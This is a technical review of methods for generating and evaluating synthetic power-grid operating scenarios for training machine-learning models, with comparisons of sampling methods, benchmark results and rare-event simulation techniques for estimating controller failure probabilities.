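*OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) applies this procedure to loads. It lets each load vary from zero to the largest value that the looser equations allow, then solves the AC optimal power flow for each sample and keeps the feasible ones. If a sample is infeasible under the looser equations too, it is used to make another cut. If it is infeasible only under the true equations, it is discarded. The procedure became slow on the 118-bus grid, so each load there was capped at twice its normal value.

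The OPF-Learn paper compares 10,000 samples from its method with 10,000 whose loads were drawn uniformly within ±20%, counting the distinct combinations of active limits (those that constrain the cheapest dispatch) in each set. On a 5-bus grid, the OPF-Learn samples contained 774 combinations and the uniform samples 13. The counts were 9,931 and 7 on a 30-bus grid, and 9,980 and 2,731 on the 118-bus grid.

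These high counts have two problems. If 10,000 samples show 9,980 different combinations, at least 9,960 of them occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate then gives at least a 99.6% chance that the next sample would show a new combination, though this is approximate because successive hit-and-run samples are not independent. OPF-Learn had therefore reached only a small part of the possible combinations. OPF-Learn also sampled a much wider load range than the method it was compared with, so the gain could have come from the range rather than from the cuts or the hit-and-run sampling.

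### Searching for solutions that are far apart

Ventura Nadal and Chevalier (2023), in *Scalable Bilevel Optimization for Generating Maximally Representative OPF Datasets*, gave both sides of their comparison the same range, from half to twice the normal load. Their method, RAMBO, builds a data set one solution at a time. At each step, it searches for loads whose cheapest dispatch is as different as possible from all the solutions found so far. With generator outputs g, loads d and voltages v, it maximises

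Σⱼ ( ln‖g − gⱼ‖ + ln‖d − dⱼ‖ + ln‖v − vⱼ‖ ),

where j runs over the earlier solutions and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences. The logarithm falls steeply as a distance approaches zero, so a new solution that nearly repeats an old one scores badly even if it is far from all the others.

The search is difficult because finding the cheapest dispatch for each candidate set of loads is itself an optimisation. Ventura Nadal and Chevalier replace this inner problem with the equations that an optimum must satisfy, and relax one group of them slightly to make the problem easier to solve. They then solve an ordinary optimal power flow for the loads the solver finds and store the result. Because the solver searches for the best point near its start, they restart it from random positions, but they still cannot guarantee that a solution is the farthest possible.

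On the 57-bus grid, 100 RAMBO samples spanned almost the same range of loads as 100 uniform samples. But the RAMBO samples' average range of voltages was 2.8 times as wide, and their ranges of active generator output and line flow were more than twice as wide. Checking only the spread of the loads would therefore have missed how little the rest of the grid varied in the uniform samples. On the 118-bus grid, 48 buses came within 1% of their lower voltage limit in at least one RAMBO sample, while none did in the uniform samples.

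### Choosing the total load first

Baù and colleagues developed HEDGeOPF, a method that requires less computation and controls the total load directly. They draw a total uniformly between the lowest and highest values that the loads and generators allow. They then use hit-and-run to draw individual loads from the thin slice of the polytope with approximately that total. A thicker slice would bring back some of the clustering, so they limit the deviation from the drawn total to 0.1% of the full range of totals.

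HEDGeOPF repairs infeasible cases instead of removing them. Its optimal power flow may adjust the loads, but a heavy penalty on adjustments ensures that the solver makes them only when the original loads are infeasible. After the first batch, the program drops extreme load totals at which no case has a solution and samples more heavily where solutions are scarce. The repairs save much computing time, but the final loads no longer follow their original sampling distribution, so the data cannot directly provide a failure probability.

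### Four methods on the same grids

Baù and colleagues compared HEDGeOPF with uniform sampling, OPF-Learn and RAMBO. They let loads vary by ±100% in all four methods, although OPF-Learn allowed a wider range of reactive loads. As a reference, they included Lovett and colleagues' data, in which loads vary by the commonly used ±20%. They took 10,000 samples per method on each of nine grids with 30 to 4,661 buses, but OPF-Learn and RAMBO ran only on the four smallest grids.

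They scored the data in three ways. The first score, spread, measures how evenly a variable fills its feasible range. They divide the range into B bins (100, for example), let π_b be the share of samples in bin b, and calculate

spread = −Σ π_b log π_b / log B,

averaged over all variables of the same type. It is 100% if the samples fill the bins equally and 0% if they all fall in one bin.

The diversity score classes each variable in a sample as at its lower limit, at its upper limit or at neither, and is the share of variables whose status differs between two samples, averaged over pairs of samples. The frequency score starts from the share of samples in which each limit is reached, capped at 50%. These shares are added up and divided by the largest number of limits reached at least once under any method, so a data set gets a lower score if it misses some of those limits. The frequency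 score alone would be misleading, because a generator stuck at full output in every sample would get the maximum frequency score but a diversity score of zero.

The 118-bus grid was the largest on which every method ran:

| Score on the 118-bus grid (%) | Uniform ±20% | Uniform ±100% | OPF-Learn | RAMBO | HEDGeOPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of generator output | 10.8 | 18.1 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 24.7 |
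| Spread of voltage | 28.2 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Frequency of generator output limits | – | 20.4 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Frequency of voltage limits | – | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 2.7 |
| Frequency of line limits | – | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

OPF-Learn's advantage largely disappeared once uniform sampling had a comparable range. On the 57-bus grid, OPF-Learn's spread of generator output was 13.7%, compared with 33.4% for uniform sampling. OPF-Learn had the widest spread of reactive generator output on some small grids, which Baù and colleagues attribute to its wider range of reactive loads.

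On the five largest grids, where only uniform sampling and HEDGeOPF ran, the diversity scores were:

| Grid | Generator limits: ±20% | ±100% | HEDGeOPF | Line limits: ±20% | ±100% | HEDGeOPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 buses | 1.0% | 9.4% | 47.4% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| 1,354 buses | 2.6% | 19.2% | 44.8% | 0.09% | 1.43% | 2.87% |
| 2,000 buses | 0.4% | 5.6% | 44.5% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
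| 2,869 buses | 2.1% | 9.6% | 39.9% | 0.14% | 0.64% | 1.27% |
| 4,661 buses | 2.8% | 20.2% | 43.4% | 0.51% | 4.56% | 7.19% |

Widening the range from ±20% to ±100% helped a lot, and controlling the total load helped further. In the ±20% data, two samples from the 2,000-bus grid differed on average in the status of only 0.4% of the generator limits, so 10,000 such samples are little more than one dispatch repeated with small changes.

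RAMBO produced the most varied data on the grids where it could run. Its diversity score averaged 157% higher than HEDGeOPF's for voltage limits and 45% higher for line limits, but the two scored nearly the same for generator output. The hardest step took RAMBO an average of 92 seconds per sample on the 118-bus grid, compared with 0.81 seconds for HEDGeOPF. At those rates, 10,000 samples would take nearly 11 days of solver time with RAMBO and a little over two hours with HEDGeOPF. On the 4,661-bus grid, HEDGeOPF took 144 seconds per sample.

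RAMBO ranked higher than HEDGeOPF on most measures, even though Baù and colleagues designed both HEDGeOPF and the scores, which might have favoured their own method. The larger limitation is that they trained no networks, so their results show which data are more varied but not which produce a better controller.

On some grids, none of the methods often reached line limits. On the 57-bus grid, the frequency score for line limits was 0.1% for uniform sampling, 1.3% for RAMBO and 0.0% for the other two. Baù and colleagues warn that a network can respect the line limits throughout such a test set without having learned them, because the test cases almost never bring a line close to its limit.

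### Why filling the load space added so little

OPF-Learn samples uniformly from the space of feasible loads, but the total load in these samples still clusters around a middle value. Because the total varies little, the dispatch also varies little.

Suppose a grid has ten 100 MW generators with different running costs, and ignore line limits and losses. At a total load of 550 MW, the cheapest dispatch runs the five cheapest generators at full output, takes 50 MW from the sixth and leaves the other four off. If the total stays between 540 and 560 MW, only the sixth generator's output changes, ranging from 40 to 60 MW. Shifting load from one town to another does not change the dispatch if the total stays the same. Sampling the load space more evenly therefore adds thousands of load patterns but almost no new dispatches.

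If the total varies evenly from 0 to 1,000 MW, each generator runs at partial output in a tenth of the samples. All but the cheapest and the most expensive are also fully on in some samples and fully off in others. The fifth-cheapest generator still gets a spread score of only about 30% with 100 bins, because it is fully on or fully off in the other 90% of samples. This helps explain why the best methods scored only 20% to 25% on the 118-bus grid.

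On real grids, line limits sometimes force expensive generators to run, but Baù and colleagues found the same pattern. On the five largest grids, at least 80% of generators in the ±20% data and at least 50% in the ±100% uniform data had a spread below 5%. Puech and colleagues address this by shuffling or rescaling the generators' costs between samples, so different generators become the cheapest even when the total load is unchanged.

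### Learned generators

Some researchers train a neural network to generate the scenarios, often a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from example scenarios and can then turn pure noise into new scenarios.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*, generate a complete grid in three stages: the layout of buses and lines, then the lines' electrical properties, and finally the loads over time. Their training data for each test grid were 2,000 variants that they made by rewiring it, combined with load records from a Pittsburgh utility. After ordinary training, they ran a power flow on each scenario the model generated and rewarded the model with

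½ × (1 if the power flow has a solution, otherwise 0) + ½ × exp(−τ × total limit violations),

where τ sets how harshly violations count.

On the 118-bus grid, the power flow had a solution for 92.8% of the model's scenarios and 78.6% of those from random rewiring. After the loss of a single line, these figures fell to 68.5% and 41.3%. This test is weaker than N-1 security because a solution may still include overloaded lines. Resemblance to the original grid did not ensure feasibility. On a 36-bus grid, random rewiring matched some statistics of the network's structure almost perfectly, yet fewer of its scenarios had a solution than the model's did.

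The reward makes the scenarios more usable as starting points, but it also steers the model away from states that violate limits, which a developer may need when looking for a controller's failures. Xiao and colleagues checked resemblance with a statistical distance between whole sets of scenarios. Such a distance hardly changes if the generated set omits a region that contains one in 10,000 real scenarios.

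Tran and colleagues trained a diffusion model to propose the line outage most likely to cause voltage collapse at a given operating point. For each training example, they drew loads between 50% and 150% of normal, removed a random line, and raised the loads until the voltage was about to collapse. They kept the 10% of examples with the smallest margin before collapse. They then ranked the model's proposals by severity among all possible single outages. All the proposals fell in the more severe half on a 14-bus grid, 99% did on a 30-bus grid, and 83% did on the 118-bus grid. Picking lines at random would give about 50%.

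That helps a developer decide which outages to simulate first, but it does not replace the full list. The 118-bus grid has only 186 possible outages, so a developer can simulate them all. The procedure also discards every training example for which the collapse calculation finds no solution. Some of those failures may be numerical, but others may be cases in which the grid had already collapsed, and the model is never trained on them.

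### Realistic states and rare ones

Historical records contain only real loads, but they are too short to include every plausible state. *Using Vine Copulas to Generate Representative System States for Machine Learning* (Konstantelos, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extends these records with a statistical model called a vine copula. A copula describes how variables move together, separately from how each one varies alone, and a vine copula builds this joint pattern from pairs of variables. Once fitted to past data, it can generate any number of new states in which, for example, neighbouring towns still peak at the same time.

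Venzke and colleagues object that sampling from historical data can miss parts of the secure region and abnormal conditions. Past patterns also go out of date as wind farms, solar panels and electric vehicles change the grid.

Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac (2023), in *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment*, treat sampling as a balance between historically relevant conditions and rare but feasible ones. Baù and colleagues summarise them as arguing that maximising coverage can make the samples less realistic and less informative. The same researchers had also proposed a method for covering rare states, in *Split-based sequential sampling for realtime security assessment*. It places each new sample in the middle of the largest empty part of the feasible space, and they score the samples by the volume of their convex hull. A larger hull does not show whether the grid will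 ever enter the added states, or whether the samples reach different limits.

Puech and colleagues combine the two approaches. They set each load i at time t to

loadᵢ,ₜ = normal loadᵢ × rₜ × εᵢ,ₜ,

where rₜ follows a real record of total demand, such as the hourly figures for Texas in 2025, and ε is a separate random factor for each load. Because rₜ multiplies every load, the total rises and falls as it does in reality. The drawback is that all loads rise and fall together, apart from the random factor, so the data will rarely include an hour when one city is at its peak and another is unusually quiet.

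They tested the result against a year of half-hourly records from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. They compared 15,000 real states with 15,000 synthetic ones on a simplified model of its network with about 1,200 buses, using essentially the same spread score as Baù and colleagues. The scores were close for every variable except reactive load, which varied slightly more in the real data.

This is one of the few checks of synthetic grid data against a real network, but a spread score measures how widely values vary, not where they lie. If real voltages always fell in the upper half of their range and synthetic voltages in the lower half, the two sets could have identical scores with no states in common. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established measure of how similar synthetic operating conditions are to real ones, or of how well performance on synthetic benchmarks carries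 over to a real grid.

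## Experiments that train on one set of grid scenarios and test on another

A more varied data set is worth generating only if a model trained on it makes fewer mistakes. To test this, researchers train the same type of model on the same number of samples from different sources, then score each trained model on several test sets. Models tend to do well on test data from the same source as their training data, so scores on data from other sources are more informative.

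### Walking to the security boundary

Many grid researchers concentrate their samples near the security boundary because they expect a classifier to learn most from the cases that are hardest to tell apart. Giraud and colleagues found no published evidence that this improves the classifiers, so they tested it on 39-bus and 162-bus grids, using a five-step process to generate the boundary samples.

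1. Tighten the bounds. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest value that each voltage, and each voltage angle difference across a line, can take under a looser, convex version of the grid's equations. The narrower ranges bring the looser equations closer to the true ones, so the program runs this step three times.
2. Cut away impossible states with flat boundaries, as in the polytope methods described earlier.
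3. Draw 4,000 starting points from the remaining region. If a point breaks a limit, the program also finds the nearest point that breaks none.
4. Walk from the starting points towards the security boundary.
5. Repair the results. The walks change only the generators' active power, so many of the points they reach break a voltage or reactive power limit. The program moves each of these to the nearest feasible point and recalculates its damping.

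During a walk, the program changes each generator's output slightly and measures the effect on ζ, the damping ratio of the least damped oscillation. It then moves the operating point x in the direction that brings ζ towards the required 3% fastest:

x_next = x − α ∇|ζ(x) − 3%|.

The step size α shrinks as the gap closes, so the walk doesn't overshoot. Once ζ is between 2.75% and 3.25%, the program stores the point, checks its neighbours, and takes up to 15 more steps inside this band.

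The researchers compared these data with Latin hypercube samples of the whole input range and with samples from importance sampling without reweighting. They took 10,000 samples per method and used three quarters of them to train a decision tree, which labels a state by applying up to five yes-or-no tests. In the boundary-walk data, 85% of the samples for the smaller grid and 79% for the larger one lay inside the band.

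They scored the trees by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts secure points that the tree labels secure, FP insecure points that it labels secure, and FN secure points that it labels insecure. A perfect tree scores 1. The last column below uses only boundary-walk points with damping between 2.9% and 3.1%.

| Grid and training data | Latin hypercube test | Importance-sampled test | Boundary-walk test | Closest to the boundary |
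|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, Latin hypercube | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 39 buses, importance sampling | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 39 buses, boundary walks | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 162 buses, Latin hypercube | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 162 buses, importance sampling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 162 buses, boundary walks | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

On the 162-bus grid, the decision tree trained on Latin hypercube data scored 0.98 on the Latin hypercube test and 0.42 on the test near the boundary. The tree trained on boundary walks scored 0.72 near the boundary and no lower than the first tree on the Latin hypercube test. The Latin hypercube data almost certainly had higher cell coverage, but it produced the worse classifier near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

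The boundary-walk tree had an advantage on the boundary test points, because they came from the same method as its training data. On the importance-sampled test for the 162-bus grid, it scored 0.82, while the tree trained on importance-sampled data scored 0.97. The walks had missed part of the boundary that importance sampling had found.

Importance sampling also had gaps in its coverage. Giraud and colleagues fitted its bell-shaped distribution to the points from a first round of 4,000 samples that landed in the band, only 110 on the 39-bus grid and 138 on the 162-bus grid. On the 39-bus grid, the resulting tree scored 0.67 on the boundary-walk test, while the Latin hypercube tree scored 0.78. Concentrating samples on one stretch of the boundary can therefore be worse than spreading them evenly.

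Even the best scores near the boundary are modest. A rule that calls every state secure has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of secure states in the test. If half the states are secure, this rule scores 0.67, not far below 0.72. F1 also weights both kinds of error equally, although an operator would much rather get a false alarm than be told that an insecure state is secure.

### Balance between secure and insecure examples

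In a separate experiment on the 162-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues used a new batch of boundary walks with unequal numbers of secure and insecure points. They trained one tree on 10,000 points drawn at random from the batch, and another on a sample with as many secure points as insecure ones. Balancing the sample raised the score near the boundary from 0.59 to 0.85, and the score on the importance-sampled test from 0.69 to 0.87.

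The gain of 0.26 is almost as large as the 0.30 gained by replacing Latin hypercube data with boundary walks in the main experiment. Balancing also takes much less computation, since the developer only has to choose differently among points already simulated. Cell coverage does not measure label balance, because it counts occupied cells regardless of the labels.

The two experiments also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Trees trained on boundary-walk data from the same method and grid scored 0.72 near the boundary in one experiment and 0.85 in the other. With one tree per data set, small differences in the table, such as 0.60 against 0.64, mean little.

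### A test set that favours none of the targeted methods

Stiasny and colleagues avoided testing a method on its own samples by simulating a full grid of test points. In their study of a proposed North Sea wind power hub, a neural network predicted the lowest damping ratio after the loss of any one turbine. It had only four inputs: the turbines' active and reactive power settings, and two controller settings. The researchers could therefore simulate every combination of 21 values per input, or 194,481 points. The same grid with ten inputs would have about 17 trillion points.

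Only 0.72% of the test points had damping between 2.75% and 3.25%, so a network could do badly there and still have a low average error. The researchers started with 625 evenly spread or random training points and added about 200 more in one of three ways:

- Directed walks moved existing points towards the 3% margin.
- In network-informed sampling, the half-trained network predicted the damping at a million random points, and the researchers simulated 200 that it placed near the margin.
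- In verification-informed sampling, an optimisation program proved that the network's prediction stayed on one side of the margin throughout certain boxes. The researchers then drew 200 points from outside these boxes.

Directed walks reduced the error near the margin the most. Network-informed sampling had a similar effect with much less computation. Verification-informed sampling did less well because the boxes ruled out only 40% to 50% of the input space, so many of its new points were far from the margin. For comparison, the researchers trained networks on 1,296 and 2,401 untargeted points. Adding about 200 targeted points could improve accuracy near the margin as much as adding a much larger number of untargeted ones.

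These results come from 100 training runs per data set, each with different starting weights, so luck in training is unlikely to explain them. However, the researchers drew each random base set only once, which they say is not enough to rank Latin hypercube against uniform sampling.

### Outages and states close to collapse

A model must also handle grid layouts missing from its training data. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) present *PF∆*, a benchmark of 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids with 14 to 2,000 buses. They sample loads with the OPF-Learn method, remove up to two lines or generators, and shuffle the generators' costs to vary the dispatch. A model receives the loads and generator settings and predicts the resulting voltages and flows.

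The benchmark also contains near-infeasible cases, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. To make one, the researchers take a solved case and raise all the loads and generator outputs in steps, aiming for 2.5 times their original values. At each step, a program estimates the next solution from the direction of the previous ones, then corrects it with Newton's method. At some point the grid can deliver no more power, and beyond it the power-flow equations have no solution. The researchers save the last solvable state as a near-infeasible case and the four states before it as extra training data.

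They score a model by how badly its answer violates the balance of power at each bus:

mismatch = √(Δp² + Δq²),

where Δp and Δq are the active and reactive power left unaccounted for. A correct answer has a mismatch of zero. The figures below are averages on the 118-bus grid for CANOS-PF, the most accurate of the three neural networks overall. One unit is 100 MVA, and the normal load on this grid averages about 36 MW per bus. Each training set had 54,000 cases unless the table gives another number.

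| Training cases | Intact grid | N-1 | N-2 | Near-infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Intact and N-1 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 |
| Intact, N-1 and N-2 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| Intact, N-1 and N-2 (18,000 cases) | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 10% near-infeasible | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 10% near-infeasible, 40% approaching it | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
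| 20% near-infeasible, 80% approaching it | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Training on single outages cut the average error on double outages from 0.56 to 0.077, although the training data contained no double outages. A likely reason is that two randomly chosen outages are often far apart, and each mainly affects the part of the grid near it. If so, the result is weaker evidence of accuracy for pairs of lines that share a corridor and take over each other's load.

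The average also doesn't show a difference in the worst cases. The largest mismatch at any bus in the N-2 tests was about 36 after training on single outages and 4.5 after training that included double outages. The first figure varied a lot between training runs, but a developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that adding double outages to the training data makes almost no difference.

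For this network, variety mattered more than quantity. Trained on 18,000 cases that included outages, it had an N-2 error of 0.13, less than a quarter of its error when trained on 54,000 cases from the intact grid. Of the other two networks, PowerFlowNet scored about the same either way, and GNS-S, a modified version of the earlier GraphNeuralSolver, did worse with the smaller, more varied set.

The total number of training cases was fixed, so adding cases from one region left fewer from others. Making near-infeasible cases 10% of the training set did not help CANOS-PF with such cases and quadrupled its error on the intact grid. When states approaching infeasibility made up another 40%, the near-infeasible error fell from 0.72 to 0.43, but the intact-grid error was still three times what it had been without any hard cases. Training only on hard cases reduced the near-infeasible error a little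 further and raised the intact-grid error to 0.45.

### Grids that the model has never seen

All three networks did badly on grids of a different size. After training on the 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF had an average mismatch of 1.7 on the intact 57-bus grid and 23 (2,300 MVA per bus) on the intact 500-bus grid, which makes the 500-bus answer useless. Newton's method had errors of about 0.00001 on the 500-bus grid when it found a solution, but from a standard starting guess it found one in only 43.4% of the test cases.

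Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, tried to improve this transfer. They trained networks on the benchmark's 30-, 57- and 118-bus grids and tested them on the 500-bus grid. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, and neither matched training on the 500-bus grid. The researchers had not tuned the networks for the 500-bus grid, so the true gap may be larger. Tens of thousands of cases from three grids still contain only three basic layouts, so a large data set can do very little to prepare a network for new ones.

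Changing the electrical properties of the lines worked better. The researchers multiplied each line's values by

max(0, 1 + σy),

where y is a random number from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes. They used the same y for all the values of one line. With σ = 0.1, the changes reduced CANOS-PF's error on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% after training on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% after training on all three small grids. In the original data the line values hardly vary, so a network can fit itself to a narrow range of numbers. GraphConv, a simpler network that does not use the lines' properties, showed no significant improvement.

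The training cases already had outages of up to two components. Adding two more random outages helped GraphConv but sometimes made CANOS-PF and PowerFlowNet worse. The researchers did not check whether the altered grids were still connected or had a solution, so the models may have trained on impossible problems. But they note that others have successfully trained models on data that included such problems, so the cause of the worse results remains uncertain.

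Coverage scores would have been misleading here. Extra outages add component combinations to the data, so combinatorial coverage would have risen even when the networks got worse. Varying the line values helped most, but a score computed over loads and outages would have stayed the same, because a coverage score measures only the parameters that the developer chose to include.

Sanghi and colleagues also looked at the worst bus in each test. Its mismatch was up to 45 times the average, reaching 775 in a case where the average was 17.

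### Adding the worst cases to the training data

A developer can search for the states where a model does worst and train on those, rather than guess which states it lacks. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used an optimisation program to find tiny input changes that alter a classifier's label, and added 1,152 examples found this way to a training set of 8,500 samples. Accuracy on fresh test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of samples whose label the program could flip with a 1% input change fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. But the retrained network also had more data, which might explain some of the improvement.

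Random tests can badly underestimate a neural network's worst errors. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest violation of grid limits that a neural network could produce for any load in a given range. This violation was up to about ten times the largest one they found by sampling. The largest violations occurred at the edges of the range, and training on a wider range than the one tested reduced them.

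This is probably partly because the total load clusters in a narrow range when each load is sampled independently. Random samples would almost never include a state with nearly all loads at their maximum, but an optimisation program can find such a state directly.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, repeated the search during training. Their networks predict the cheapest generator settings on grids with 39 to 162 buses. After every 200 of the 600 training iterations, they calculated which loads would make the network exceed a generator's limits by the most. They estimated how far from those loads the violations stayed nearly as large, and added 1,000 training points from a box of that size. To save time, they did not calculate the cheapest settings for these points, but trained the network to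 reduce its violations of the grid's equations and limits there.

A comparison network received 2,000 extra random points before training, so that a lack of data would not explain a worse result. Adding the targeted points sharply reduced the largest possible generator violation on all four grids. Adding the random points reduced it slightly on two grids and increased it on the 57-bus and 162-bus grids. This is some of the clearest evidence that the location of training points can matter more than their number.

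However, the method is hard to scale up. Each neuron in these networks is either on or off for a given input, and the optimisation program must determine which combinations are possible. The networks in this study have three layers of 20 neurons, which gives 2⁶⁰ on/off patterns, or about a billion billion. The program can rule out most of them without checking each one, but larger networks quickly become too slow to verify. The search also covered only generator limits, not voltages or line flows.

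Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, scaled to grids of up to 793 buses by changing the training objective instead of the data. They calculate limits on each layer's output over the whole input range, which is faster than an exact search but gives a looser bound on the worst violation, and then penalise that bound during training. They checked every operational limit and reported substantial reductions in worst-case violations. One of their two kinds of network predicts voltages directly, and these voltages may imply slightly different loads from those the grid has to serve. The researchers accept a total imbalance of up to 1%.

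### States that no simulator produced

These experiments can rank data sets for a given model and test, but they can't measure safety in general, because the score depends heavily on which states the researchers test. On the Latin hypercube test for the 162-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues' three trees scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the choice of training data hardly mattered.

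A large number of test points doesn't remove this problem. Stiasny and colleagues used samples to estimate how far the wind hub's settings could move from a given starting point before the network's prediction crossed the stability threshold, and compared the estimate with the exact distance. In one series of samples, the estimate was far too large until roughly the 1,100th point corrected most of the error. In another, a similar correction took several hundred thousand points. In both series, a developer would have had no sign before the correction that the estimate was wrong.

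Formal verification covers the inputs between test points, but the network's output is still checked against a model of the grid. The grids in Giraud and colleagues' decision-tree experiments had no renewable generators. Rivera and colleagues kept only cases with a solution, and they note that no benchmark yet tests whether a model can detect when none exists. If a simulator omits a relay that disconnects a wind farm at low voltage, the omission affects both the training and test data. A classifier could then score perfectly on every test and still label a state secure when the real grid would lose the wind farm.

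## Rare-event simulation and the estimation of failure probability

Error rates on chosen test states don't tell an operator how often a controller will fail in service. The direct way to find out is to draw situations at their realistic frequencies, run the controller in each one and count the failures. If the controller fails with probability p, N runs produce Np failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error e, and solving for N gives the number of runs required:

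N = (1 − p) / (p e²).

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes about 10¹⁰ plain Monte Carlo runs, or 317 years at one run per second. If 4.6 million runs all pass, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of one in a million at 99% confidence, but it doesn't estimate the probability itself. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, consider failure probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which a relative error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ plain Monte Carlo runs.

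Rare-event simulation needs far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo because it concentrates most of them on or near failures. Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting correct for this bias to estimate the failure probability p. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without estimating p.

### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the real probability density of a situation x, and q(x) the density from which an importance sampler draws. The weight of each situation and the resulting estimate are:

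w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

estimate of p = (1/N) × (sum of w(xᵢ) over the runs that fail).

The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that f can. The best q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real frequencies. Every weight would then equal p, so one run would give p exactly, but a tester would need to know p to construct this q.

As an example, suppose a controller fails only when demand exceeds its forecast by more than four standard deviations. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. The tester instead draws from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4, for which w(x) = e^(8 − 4x). Five draws might give:

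| Forecast error drawn | Does the controller fail? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | no | 0 |
| 3.7 | no | 0 |
| 4.2 | yes | 15.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.6 | yes | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5.0 | yes | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sum divided by five is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, already close to the true value. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 450 draws, a 7,000-fold reduction in the number needed. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate from the same five draws would be 60%.

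### The cross-entropy method

In a real system, the tester rarely knows where to centre q. The cross-entropy method estimates the centre over several rounds, using a danger score g(x), such as the number of seconds a line spends overloaded, and a threshold γ above which the run counts as a failure.

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current q and simulate them.
2. Rank them by danger score.
3. Set a temporary threshold that the top tenth of the batch exceeds, but never set it above γ.
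4. Refit q to the situations above the temporary threshold, counting each one in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches γ, then draw a fresh batch and compute the weighted estimate.

The temporary thresholds are necessary because the first batch usually contains no failures. Step 4 chooses the q that maximises the sum of w(xᵢ) ln q(xᵢ) over the selected situations. If q is a bell curve of fixed width, its centre moves to the weighted average of those situations.

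A controller acts many times in one run, so x is a whole path of disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. Corso and colleagues let q choose each disturbance according to the current state. The weight of a path is then

w = Πₜ f(disturbanceₜ | state) / q(disturbanceₜ | state).

The simulator's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them. Corso and colleagues trained q with techniques from reinforcement learning. On a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, their method was more accurate than plain sampling and used fewer runs.

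Long paths make the weights unstable. If the sampling density q makes each of 100 disturbances twice as likely as it really is, the path's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a few paths with larger weights determine the estimate. Defensive importance sampling limits the weights by drawing some paths from the true density f. If half the paths come from f and each weight has the average of the two densities as its denominator, no weight can exceed 2.

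### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Splitting methods divide one rare event into a chain of more common ones. With rising thresholds γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K = γ,

P(g > γ) = P(g > γ₁) × P(g > γ₂ | g > γ₁) × … × P(g > γ_K | g > γ_(K−1)).

A probability of one in a million can be estimated in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The program simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that pass the first threshold, and refills the batch with varied copies of them. It then counts how many pass the next threshold. Subset simulation varies the copies by making small random changes to their inputs. It accepts or rejects each change so that the copies keep their realistic relative frequencies, and it rejects any change that takes a copy back below the threshold. Other versions copy a run partway through and continue each copy with new random disturbances.

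With 1,000 independent runs at each of the six steps, the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match it. Copies resemble their parents, so the runs are not fully independent and the true error is larger. Arief, Bai and colleagues say in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that they know of no proof that the full method, including copying, is efficient.

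Splitting and cross-entropy also need a danger score that rises as the system approaches failure. If a relay disconnects a generator without any earlier change in the score, the score can't guide either method toward that failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find a likely path to failure. The learning program controls the disturbances rather than the system under test. In one driving study that Corso and colleagues describe, it controlled a pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor noise, and received a reward when the car hit the pedestrian. The search also favours probable disturbances, so its target is the failure path with the largest value of

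Σₜ ln f(disturbanceₜ | state).

The likelihood term steers the search away from crashes caused by sequences of events that would never happen. An engineer can study the path the search finds and often see what went wrong.

The probability of one failure path can understate the total probability of failure, because many other paths may also fail. Adaptive stress testing can also keep returning to one kind of failure. In Corso and colleagues' pendulum example, it concentrated on a single way of falling, whereas their sampler reproduced the range of failures. A tester can restart the search or penalise repeats to find other kinds of failure, but the resulting list still doesn't give a failure rate.

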